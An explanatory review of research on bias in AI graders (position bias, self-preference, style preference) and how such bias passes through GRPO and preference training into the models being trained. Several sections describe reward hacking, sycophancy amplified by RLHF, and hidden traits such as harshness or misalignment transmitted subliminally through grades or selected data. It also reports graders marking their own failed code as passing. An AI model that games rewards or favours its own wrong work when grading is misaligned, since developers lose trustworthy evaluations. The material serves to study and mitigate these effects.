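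### Did position decide the closest pairs?

If position bias works like an umpire's bias, it should matter most when the two summaries are closest in quality. Zarei and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, but they did measure how similar the summaries in each pair were. They used a language model to estimate similarity in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Pairs where the grader chose the same slot twice averaged 0.876 and pairs with a consistent winner averaged 0.868, a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A measure based on sentence structure gave an even smaller difference.

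Graders tended to answer "equal" when the two answers were more similar. Pairs they called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs in which they named a winner both times.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that position decides near-ties, because similar summaries aren't necessarily close in quality. Two summaries can be almost identical except for one wrong number, and two very different summaries can be equally good. All the pairs were also quite similar, so there was little variation to test. Zarei and colleagues think graders rely on position when they find little else to separate the summaries.

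The results by criterion fit that explanation. With both the assessments and the "equal" option, and with the summaries placed first, GPT-5-mini chose the same slot twice in 20% of comparisons of informativeness and in none of the comparisons of fluency. Most of the summaries were probably fluent enough for "equal" to be an easy answer. Deciding which summary had kept the more important facts required weighing real differences, and position had more influence on those verdicts. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, since position also affected many of its verdicts on fluency.

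### Repeating the same comparison

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often a grader contradicts itself. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two strong answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. When they scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict.

The verdicts varied more on some tasks than on others. The grader gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three tasks in ten, while on a similar number, more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority. The grader can therefore be consistent even when two answers have nearly equal scores. Yagubyan also divided the tasks into easy and hard ones, but based the division on how much the verdicts varied, so comparing the two groups can't show that closeness caused the variation.

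The study can't fully separate noise from position bias either, because the order of the answers varied at random between repetitions. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was for answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first position, but acknowledges that self-preference could contribute, since GPT-4o-mini wrote one of the answers in each pair.

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order measures only random variation in the grader's choices. A grader that always favors the same position will look perfectly reliable until someone swaps the answers. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the graders tested, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but also one of the most biased by position.

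### How large a lean reaches clear cases?

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimate position bias as a single number for each grader. In their model, the logarithm of the odds that the grader picks answer A over answer B is

2θ + 2β if A comes first, and 2θ − 2β if A comes second.

Here θ is A's advantage in quality and β is the grader's preference for the first position. We can't separate the two using one order, because a high θ and a high β have the same effect. With both orders, half the sum gives 2θ and half the difference gives 2β.

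The researchers first checked the method on 1,000 simulated comparisons with a known bias, then applied it to 1,000 pairs of summaries that eight people had also rated. β was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A negative β means a lean toward the second summary, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lean was too small to distinguish from zero.

The table shows how, according to the model, a constant bias would affect close and clear comparisons when a grader names a winner. In the last column, the better answer comes first and would win 99% of the time without the bias.

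| Grader | Chance of picking the second answer in an exact tie | Chance of picking the clearly better first answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 47% |

GPT-4o-mini's bias has a large effect on ties and a small one on clear cases, as with umpires. Claude Haiku 4.5's bias is strong enough to reverse many clear verdicts too. It chose the summary shown second in both orders 794 times, and the summary shown first in both orders once. How far a constant bias reaches beyond near-ties depends on its size.

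Since the model gives each grader the same β on every pair, it can't show whether the bias itself grows when the answers are close. The other studies' results are consistent with a constant bias but don't rule out one that varies.

### Do AI graders prefer their own answers?

Self-preference is harder to measure because researchers can't change who wrote an answer without changing the text. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. Both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers considered the data too limited to determine whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

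A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so newer studies compare its judgments with an outside standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference score for the answer's quality from the score a model gives its own answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other graders give it.

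Zarei and colleagues ran a similar check for self-preference on GPT-OSS-120b, the only model that both wrote and graded summaries. When it graded its own summaries, their win rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate from the other three graders. Ordinary disagreements between graders about a model's win rate were as large as 15 points, so self-preference was negligible by comparison, at least for this model.

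Bias is easier to establish on questions with a checkable answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models often favoured their own wrong answers, especially on questions they were bad at. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were more likely to favour it.

A grader that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one is not necessarily showing self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. When Qwen2.5-32B had answered a question from the multiple-choice test MMLU wrongly, it gave its own answer a 68% chance of beating a correct one. With another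 model's wrong answer, the figure was about 50%. Only the 17-point difference counts as self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this correction, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some graders favoured other models' answers over their own. On a set of maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B was five percentage points less likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's.

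The bias that remained was substantial in some models. On MMLU, it rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 3 points in the smallest version tested to 19 in the largest, although the figure for the largest is based on only 50 wrong answers. A model's belief in its own conclusion is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the results were consistent when the researchers used only replacement answers that made the same mistake.

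There is little direct evidence on whether AI graders favor their own answers more when two answers are close in quality. Roytburg and colleagues show that graders were about as uncertain when judging another model's wrong answer as when judging their own, which suggests that uncertainty causes most of the apparent bias. But their maths and multiple-choice tests compared right answers with wrong ones, which seem close only to a grader that can't tell them apart. For open-ended questions, they relied on other AI models to decide which answer was better. A direct test would measure the quality gap independently and compare the remaining self-preference on near-ties with that on clear cases.

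### Errors on clear cases

An AI grader can read every word of an answer and still not know whether it is right, unlike an umpire watching a pitch down the middle. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 attempts. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers in the prompt misled it. When the researchers gave it a reference solution it had written beforehand, failures fell to three.

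Some early graders also favored padded answers. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list at the top. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the repetitive version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Later models are better at maths, but the Qwen2.5-32B example shows that the problem persisted after 2023. Even when neither answer was its own, the model did no better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong one on questions it had got wrong. So a comparison can be a close call for the grader even when one answer is clearly better. If the grader then decides by position or author, it can choose a wrong answer over a right one, which is a larger error than in a true near-tie, where only a point or two is at stake.

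*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents automated tests for errors of this kind. One adds an invented book reference to the worse answer, which should not change the grader's verdict. Another puts faulty reasoning into an answer, which the grader should notice. Across twelve tests, the six models studied performed well overall but showed significant biases on certain tasks.

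### How AI graders differ from referees

A prompt that includes majority opinion can play the role of a sports crowd for an AI grader. In one test, Ye and colleagues tell the grader that 90% of people believe a particular answer is better. They cite earlier research suggesting that majority opinion can make AI graders less fair.

So far, the research on close calls applies to AI graders much better than the research on close contests. An AI grader usually sees one comparison at a time and doesn't know the running score, so it can't favour a side because a ranking is nearly level unless the prompt reveals the score or says what depends on the verdict. Including this information would be a fair test of whether AI graders respond to stakes as Spanish referees appeared to, but that test is not among Ye and colleagues' twelve.

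A league divides its matches among dozens of officials, whose individual leanings partly cancel out. A developer may use a single model for every comparison, and all its copies have the same leanings. Different models are more independent, but not fully. Yagubyan's two graders reached the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 tasks. Zarei and colleagues' four graders agreed only moderately on individual pairs, but three of them strongly favored the second slot when the summaries were placed first, so a panel of those three would have kept most of the bias.

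AI graders are much easier to experiment on than referees. Researchers studying stoppage time had to compare different matches and adjust for other differences between them. An AI grader can judge the same pair of answers again with one detail changed, and the first verdict won't affect the second unless the prompt includes it. Each pair therefore serves as its own control, which is why the swap test showed DeepSeek-V3.1's lean so clearly.

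The method works only if the changed detail doesn't affect an answer's quality. Swapping the order of the answers meets that condition, but lengthening an answer or rewriting it in another model's style may not. The result may also apply only to the prompt tested. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A developer who tests a grader with one prompt and then uses another can't assume that the bias will have the same size or direction.

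## What can a biased AI grader do to a model it trains?

A biased AI grader that supplies training reward has a more lasting effect than a biased referee, whose calls in one match do not change how the teams play the next. Each verdict slightly changes the model, which then writes the answers for the next verdicts. If the grader slightly prefers answers that contain a certain figure of speech, each reward makes the model a little more likely to use it. Home bias largely cancels out over a season because every team plays at home, but the grader's thousands of rewards all push one model in the same direction.

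A trait here is any feature of an answer that is unrelated to its merit, such as the figure of speech. How much of a trait the model picks up depends on how strongly the grader favors that trait and how the training method turns verdicts into changes to the model.

### Learning from choices and from scores

In preference training, the grader picks the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model on many such choices. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the chosen answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training makes each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers can also use the choices to train a separate reward model, which then scores new answers.

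A choice records which answer won but not by how much, so a near-tie gets the same label as a clear win. In the earlier model of near-ties, a two-point bias raised one side's share of wins from 50% to 54%. If the bias favors answers with the trait, they would gain about 1,200 extra wins in a dataset of 30,000 such choices.

The other common method works with scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

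1. The model writes a group of answers to one question (64 in the original experiments).
2. The grader gives each answer a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is called the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

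*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a standard part of training language models. The scores these methods use can come from a program that checks the answer, a reward model, or an AI grader with a list of criteria.

### Why a tiny bias can matter in GRPO

Subtracting the mean makes some biases harmless. If a grader favours a particular model by adding two points to everything it writes, and that model wrote the whole group, the mean also rises by two points and every advantage stays the same. A bias affects training only if it favours some of the model's answers over others.

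Let *q* be the merit of an answer, and let *x* be 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it does not. A grader that gives a bonus of *b* for the trait awards the score

*r* = *q* + *b* × *x*.

If all the answers in a group are equal in merit, only the bonus separates their scores. Subtracting the mean leaves *b* × (*x* − mean of *x*), and the standard deviation of the scores is *b* × (standard deviation of *x*). Dividing one by the other cancels *b*, and the advantage is

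(*x* − mean of *x*) / (standard deviation of *x*).

A bonus of a tenth of a point therefore trains the model as strongly as a bonus of fifty points. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the case where one answer in a group scores slightly higher than the rest. In a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, the same as if one answer had been right and seven wrong.

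When the answers differ in merit, the bias supplies only part of the signal. Let *m* be the standard deviation of merit within the group and *t* the standard deviation of the bonus. If the trait is unrelated to merit, the bias's share of the variance is

*t*² / (*m*² + *t*²).

The table applies this to a two-point bonus when half the answers have the trait, so *t* is one point. The last column gives the average advantage of answers with the trait minus that of answers without it, ignoring a small correction for group size.

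| Spread of merit (*m*) | Bias's share of the variance | Advantage gap in favour of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1 point | 50% | 1.4 |
| 3 points | 10% | 0.6 |
| 10 points | 1% | 0.2 |

The 1% in the last row understates the effect of the bias over a long training run. Differences in merit help the trait on some questions and hurt it on others, but the bonus helps it every time. In a group of eight, chance differences in merit typically shift the gap by about 0.7 in either direction. After 50 questions, the accumulated effect of the bias is about twice as large as the accumulated chance variation, and after 1,000 questions it is about nine times as large.

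### Noise, coarse marks and other versions of GRPO

Real graders also make random errors, which weaken the effect of the bias in any one group. If each mark is typically off by five points, the two-point bonus accounts for only about 4% of the variance in a group of equally good answers, and the gap falls from 2.0 to 0.4. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that random error can also give an answer an advantage with the wrong sign, most easily when the answer is close to the group's average. These errors largely cancel out over a long training run, and averaging several readings of each answer reduces them further, so the bias makes up a larger share of the signal.

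Coarse marks make the effect of a small bias uneven. If a grader rounds its marks to the nearest ten, a two-point bonus changes the mark in about a fifth of cases, by ten points. In the other four fifths of groups with equally good answers, every answer gets the same mark and the model learns nothing from them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* proposes counting these groups as one measure of how useful a grader is for training. Most implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, so a bias much smaller than that constant has little effect.

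Some versions of GRPO do not divide by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division gives too much weight to questions on which nearly all the answers score the same, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves it out. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of questions, so a group with small score differences has a small effect.

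Dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation can greatly increase the effect of a grader's bias. Suppose the answers are equally good on half of the questions, and on the other half their merit has a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the answers get a two-point bonus and there is no noise, the bias accounts for about 50% of the total variance with the division and about 0.5% without it. Without the division, *b* no longer cancels, but a consistent bonus can still build up over a long run.

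Experiments support dropping the division when scores are noisy and close together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without it in that situation, and little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generators. When a reward model gives a group of images nearly identical scores, the division magnifies the differences, and the generator learns to exploit them. Neither study separates consistent bias from random error, so they confirm that the division magnifies small differences but don't show the long-run effect of a bias.

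Training can favor some answers over others even when the grader is impartial. Standard GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per word than a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that wrong answers became much shorter without this division, even though the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

### How far can a trait spread?

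Many training methods include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what such training does to a trait if it runs to completion. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by

exp(*β* × *r*),

where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the training pressure, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If answers with and without the trait are otherwise equally good, a bonus of *b* multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(*β* × *b*). For a trait that starts in 10% of answers, the share rises to 23% when *β* × *b* is 1, to 45% when it is 2 and to 86% when it is 4.

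They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The bias in their analysis comes from people who prefer agreeable answers, but the same formula applies to any source of reward. In their experiments, the reward often favoured agreement, and this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

The formula also limits how much a biased grader can change the model. If the original model almost never shows the trait, training has very little to reward. Because the penalty is weighed against the raw reward, a very small bonus moves the model only slightly unless the pressure is strong. Dividing by the group's standard deviation weakens that protection, since it turns a small bonus into a full-sized advantage wherever the answers are equally good. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the penalty because a program checks the answers, a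 reason that would not apply to an AI grader.

### A favourite animal learned from number sequences

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the best-known experiments, a model with a favorite animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a grader can pass on such a preference without writing any of the training data.

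The researchers used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. One copy, with no special instructions, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The other was the grader and was told that it loved cats, lions or pandas. For each sequence, the researchers labelled the continuation that best matched this preference as the chosen answer and the one that matched it least as the rejected answer. They trained one model on these choices and another on the same choices reversed, then asked both to name their favourite from a list of five animals.

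The table shows the study's effect size, which is the difference between the two models' preference for the grader's animal.

| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one round | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning, two rounds | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| DPO, one round | 13.3 | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| DPO, two rounds | 8.2 | 9.6 | 0.2 |

After one round of DPO, the model trained on the grader's choices showed the stronger preference on 82% of the questions for cats and 96% for lions. For pandas the figure was 52%, no better than chance. Over repeated rounds of DPO, the effect shrank for all three animals. Magistrali and colleagues say in their summary that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds, which is true of fine-tuning but not of DPO.

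This design gives the grader's preference far more influence than usual. A continuation's score is how likely the grader was to write it with the animal instruction, minus how likely the same model was to write it with a neutral one. The subtraction cancels whatever affects both likelihoods equally, such as whether the continuation looks sensible. In the GRPO calculation, this sets *m* close to zero, so nearly all of the signal comes from the trait.

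An ordinary AI grader also states its verdict in words, but the researchers read this one's verdict from its internal probabilities. When they instead asked the animal-loving grader to compare two continuations and name its choice, the effect disappeared or reversed. The model trained on those choices showed the stronger preference on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A grader that had acquired its preference through training passed on some of it for lions and pandas, but the result for cats was still reversed. So the experiment shows that choices can transmit a hidden preference, but not that typical AI graders transmit one.

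### Keeping the grader's full score

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the subtraction and used the grader's full score as the reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO in groups of eight. Each model wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and the grader was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal. In their design, graders with different favourite animals share between 96% and 99.6% of their effect on the scores, so the preference for a particular animal accounts for only the small remainder.

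The shared part of the reward also changes a model's opinions about animals. To separate this effect from that of the grader's bias, Kim and Choi trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one under a grader that favored the first animal and one under a grader that favored the second. They then measured how much the two models' preferences differed after 80 updates.

Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of model, type of text, pair of animals and way of giving the grader its preference. They left out two because the model broke the format rules too often. Of the other 46, they established transfer in 17, always in the direction of the grader's preference. They set the false-discovery rate at 5%, so on average no more than about one of the 17 should be a false alarm. The remaining 29 may have had no transfer, or too little to detect with 8 to 28 pairs of runs.

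The effects were small. In the established cases, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed between the paired models by a factor of about 1.02 to 1.18. Kim and Choi also had the models write out answers in twelve of the combinations. The choice of animal shifted in two of them, but neither shift remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

To check whether the graders' preferences caused the difference, Kim and Choi scored each list with both graders and rewarded both models with the average. The difference vanished in both combinations they tested, although the models changed as much as before. This was expected, since two models given identical rewards should not diverge, but it rules out the rest of the procedure as the cause.

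### How the preference gets into the scores

Kim and Choi also examined what the graders rewarded. With invented words, a grader favoured strings that shared letters with the name of the animal in its instructions. With numbers, it favoured larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal. A reader of the lists would not connect either pattern with an animal.

The grader's instruction to love the animal was only part of the reason. In six combinations, the researchers replaced "love" with "hate" in the grader's instructions, and the model still shifted toward the animal in three of them. It also did so in two when the instructions only mentioned having read about the animal. Much of what the model picked up therefore seems to be an association with the word for the animal, regardless of the attitude in the grader's instructions.

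Rewarding these patterns changes the model's favourite animal only if the model has a matching association, so that becoming more likely to write certain strings also makes it more likely to name the animal. Other models have different associations. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 usable combinations when the grader came from the other model family. They also detected none with larger, 8-billion-parameter graders, even from the same family. Those graders' scores did reflect the animal, but they favoured different lists. Most of the tests with other graders used only eight pairs of runs, so they could have missed small effects. Across all 46 combinations, however, transfer was clearly stronger from a copy of the same model than from the other family.

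### Rude, harsh and persuasive graders

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with preferences that matter more for safety. Their instructions gave one grader in each pair a preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other a preference for being polite, gentle or neutral. The models again wrote only invented words or numbers. They tested twelve combinations, with 40 pairs of runs for each.

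Transfer was established in seven of them at some point during training. At the end it was present in six, but in two of those the model had moved away from the grader's preference. The largest effect came from a grader that favored harshness, which moved Qwen3-1.7B's self-description toward "harsh" by 0.95 standard deviations of the variation between pairs of runs.

Kim and Choi write that undesirable dispositions "reach the student's answers", but those answers were about the model's own manner. They calculated how likely the model was to describe itself as rude or polite, and counted the likelier description as its choice. That choice moved in the grader's direction by at most one percentage point. They did not test whether the model became ruder or harsher in ordinary conversation.

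The effect could be larger or smaller in a commercial model. Real training runs are much longer than 80 updates, so a small effect has more time to build up. Real answers can also be openly rude, so a grader biased toward rudeness can reward it directly, without relying on letters and numbers. But real answers differ in quality, and those differences would usually affect the reward more than the bias does. A developer might also notice and remove a trait that is visible in the answers. Neither animal study used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and both used tasks in which the text had no merit to reward.

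### Selecting from existing preference data

A model can also pick up a hidden trait from the choice of which comparisons it trains on. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) trained models on selected parts of existing preference data. One model answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. They explain this by saying that most examples have a slight positive or negative correlation with any given behaviour, and selecting only examples with positive correlations can produce a strong combined effect.

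These effects carried over to models from other families, unlike the transfer in Kim and Choi's experiments. The difference may come from the data, since models share more associations about ordinary questions and answers than about random numbers. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected data that made models sycophantic or misaligned, and developed a method that can recover a description of the hidden trait from the data. In both studies, researchers selected the data with a trait in mind. A slightly biased AI grader that filters data would make a much less extreme selection.

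### A habit that spread through commercial models

The clearest case from a large model involves a visible trait, the habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to do this. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. One goblin in an answer could be harmless or even charming, much as one generous call is defensible, and OpenAI did not see a serious problem until the habit had grown over several versions.

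OpenAI traced much of it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task, the reward for the personality tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

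The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained the creatures, the model wrote more such answers, and some of these became training data for later models.

The case shows that a preference for a trivial trait can build up in a large model and spread beyond the situation where it was rewarded. It is weaker evidence about very small biases. OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high" and does not report the size of the score difference or whether an AI grader produced it. The Nerdy personality's instructions also asked for playful language, which accounts for some of the goblin mentions. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature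 words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality.

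## Which grading rules limit a biased AI grader?

Developers can restrict an AI grader in advance instead of removing a bias after training. They can control what it sees, add other graders, or limit which of its verdicts count. Each rule counters some biases but not others.

### Swapping the order of the answers

The usual protection against position bias is to show the grader each pair of answers in both orders. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), an answer wins only if the grader prefers it both times, and inconsistent pairs count as ties.

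Suppose a grader adds two points to whichever answer comes first. An answer that is better by more than two points wins in both orders. If the gap is smaller, whichever answer comes first wins, so the rule calls the pair a tie. The rule therefore produces ties only when the gap is smaller than the position bias, and the bias favors neither answer.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a grader's preference for a particular author, because that preference applies in either position. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had graders from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare the families' answers to 194 prompts. No grader judged its own answers, but it could favour those of a related model. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. After the researchers counted those pairs as ties, answers still received 6.7 percentage points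 more support from graders of their own family than from the others.

Graders' preference for a certain style also persists when the order of the answers is swapped. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the five clearly preferred the formatted version, by margins of 40 to 76 percentage points. Swapping the order changed the graders' preference by at most six points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

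Swapping doubles the number of calls to the grader, and it can discard correct verdicts. In Soumik's tests on MT-bench, it raised agreement with human preferences by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, which counts every tie as an error when one answer is clearly better, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

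Verdicts that stay the same when the two summaries are swapped rarely contradict each other. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries in which the grader had named a consistent winner for every pair. At most 1.7% of these sets were circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But only 117 to 365 of 800 sets met that condition, depending on the grader and the prompt layout.

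### Hiding who wrote the answer

Removing authors' names takes almost no effort, and names can have a large effect on grades. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that false author labels shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of authorship labels from that of writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then graded one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Because no model had written the sentences, style could not reveal who had made a selection. Without labels, the researchers found no overall self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader. A selection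 scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the prompt called it the grader's own than when the prompt attributed it to another model. The label had this effect whether it was true or false.

Ordinary answers have a style, and a grader may recognise its own. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied cases in which a grader's own answer to a reading-comprehension question was wrong and its rival's was right. Replacing two words of the grader's answer with synonyms made the grader less likely to recognise it as its own and less likely to prefer it. Human raters judged the altered answers as good as the originals.

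The researchers then had each grader paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's style. Self-preference increased, even though the paraphrasing should have hidden the author more thoroughly. With no difference in style left, the graders apparently chose the conclusion they agreed with. Blind grading can't prevent that, because a grader has to read the conclusion to judge it.

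Sometimes a developer can make self-preference irrelevant by having a model grade only its own answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 grades answers it wrote under different search settings, so a preference for its own writing should not favor any setting. This works only for comparing versions of a system built on the same model.

### Using graders from different families

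If each grader favours models from its own family, a mixed panel dilutes the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that this extra support ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. With one grader from each of the four families, the Gemma and Llama graders' preferences would partly cancel in a contest between Gemma and Llama, leaving Gemma with an advantage of roughly one point.

An unbalanced panel keeps more of the bias than a balanced one. When one grader on the panel was related to one of the two competitors, 18.5% of results differed from those of a balanced panel. Any change of graders would produce some of these differences, since removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results.

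A panel also adds less information than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine graders from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If *k* graders make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

independent votes. On the main set of 1,000 questions φ was 0.39, so the nine graders were worth 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

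The best single grader did about as well as the panel on one set of questions (71.8% against 72.0%) and better on the other two (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). But the best grader was not the same model on every set, and a developer without an answer key would not know which to choose. A panel still offers some protection against picking a poor grader.

Correlated errors don't prove that graders favour the same side, but several model families do share some preferences. In Soumik's study, the four graders that preferred formatted text came from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so a panel of them would keep that bias. Dropping the highest and lowest marks would not help, for the same reason as with human judges.

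Developers could exclude every grader related to a competitor, as gymnastics does in its apparatus finals, but few unrelated graders remain when there are many competitors. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that models from different companies may also be related, through similar training data or because one learned from another's outputs. A panel of nine graders needs nine times as many model calls as a single grader.

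### Detailed criteria and checkable answers

A criterion such as "the answer contains no commas" leaves a grader less discretion than a request to pick the better answer. Pombal and colleagues tested whether such criteria stop models from favoring their own answers. Twelve models graded their own and each other's answers against criteria that a program could check, so the researchers knew the correct verdicts.

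On simple instructions, eleven of the twelve graders were more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when the answer was their own, although the difference was statistically clear for only two. The effect was larger for code. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly marked the test as passed about 20 times as often for its own programs as for unrelated models' programs. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which could explain part of the difference, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three groups of cases matched for difficulty.

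Grading each criterion separately produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparison, but about as much as asking for a single overall score. Taking a majority vote of graders from five model families reduced self-preference further but did not eliminate it. On medical answers, where many criteria require judgment, GPT-5 scored itself about four points out of 100 higher than the panel did, after adjustment for its general leniency.

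If a program can check a criterion, the developer can use the program's result instead of the AI grader's. That removes the grader's discretion, though someone still has to decide what to test. Writing good criteria also takes a lot of work. The medical test set has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

General headings take less work but have less effect. Soumik asked graders to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before choosing a winner. This changed their agreement with people on MT-bench by −1.0 to +2.2 points. Asking the grader to reason step by step reduced the preference for formatted text from 76 points to 60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 in Claude Sonnet 4. Combining the headings, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the answers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest figure in the study.

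### Tossing a coin when answers are close

A more direct rule is to settle near-ties at random instead of letting the grader decide them. Whether this works depends on who decides which pairs are close.

In the earlier model, the merit gap between A and B has a standard deviation *s* of 20 points, and the grader gives A a bonus of two points, or 0.1*s*. If the tie band extends five points, or 0.25*s*, on either side of zero, about a fifth of all comparisons fall inside it.

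If the biased grader's own scores define the band, the bonus shifts both edges. A wins outright with a real lead of more than three points, but B needs more than seven. A therefore gains half a win whenever its real lead is between three and five points, and another half whenever B's lead is between five and seven. Together these gains nearly equal what A gained without the band. In general, A's extra share of wins changes from *b* × *f*(0) to

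*b* × *f*(*t*),

where *b* is the bonus, *t* is the distance from zero to the edge of the band, and *f* is again the density of merit gaps. At 0.25*s* the density is only 3% lower than at zero, so the band removes only 3% of A's advantage.

| Rule | A's share of wins | Share of the grader's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| No band | 54.0% | 0.5% |
| Biased grader's scores define the band, coin toss inside | 53.9% | 3.5% |
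| Accurate independent measure defines the band, coin toss inside | 50.0% | 3.1% |
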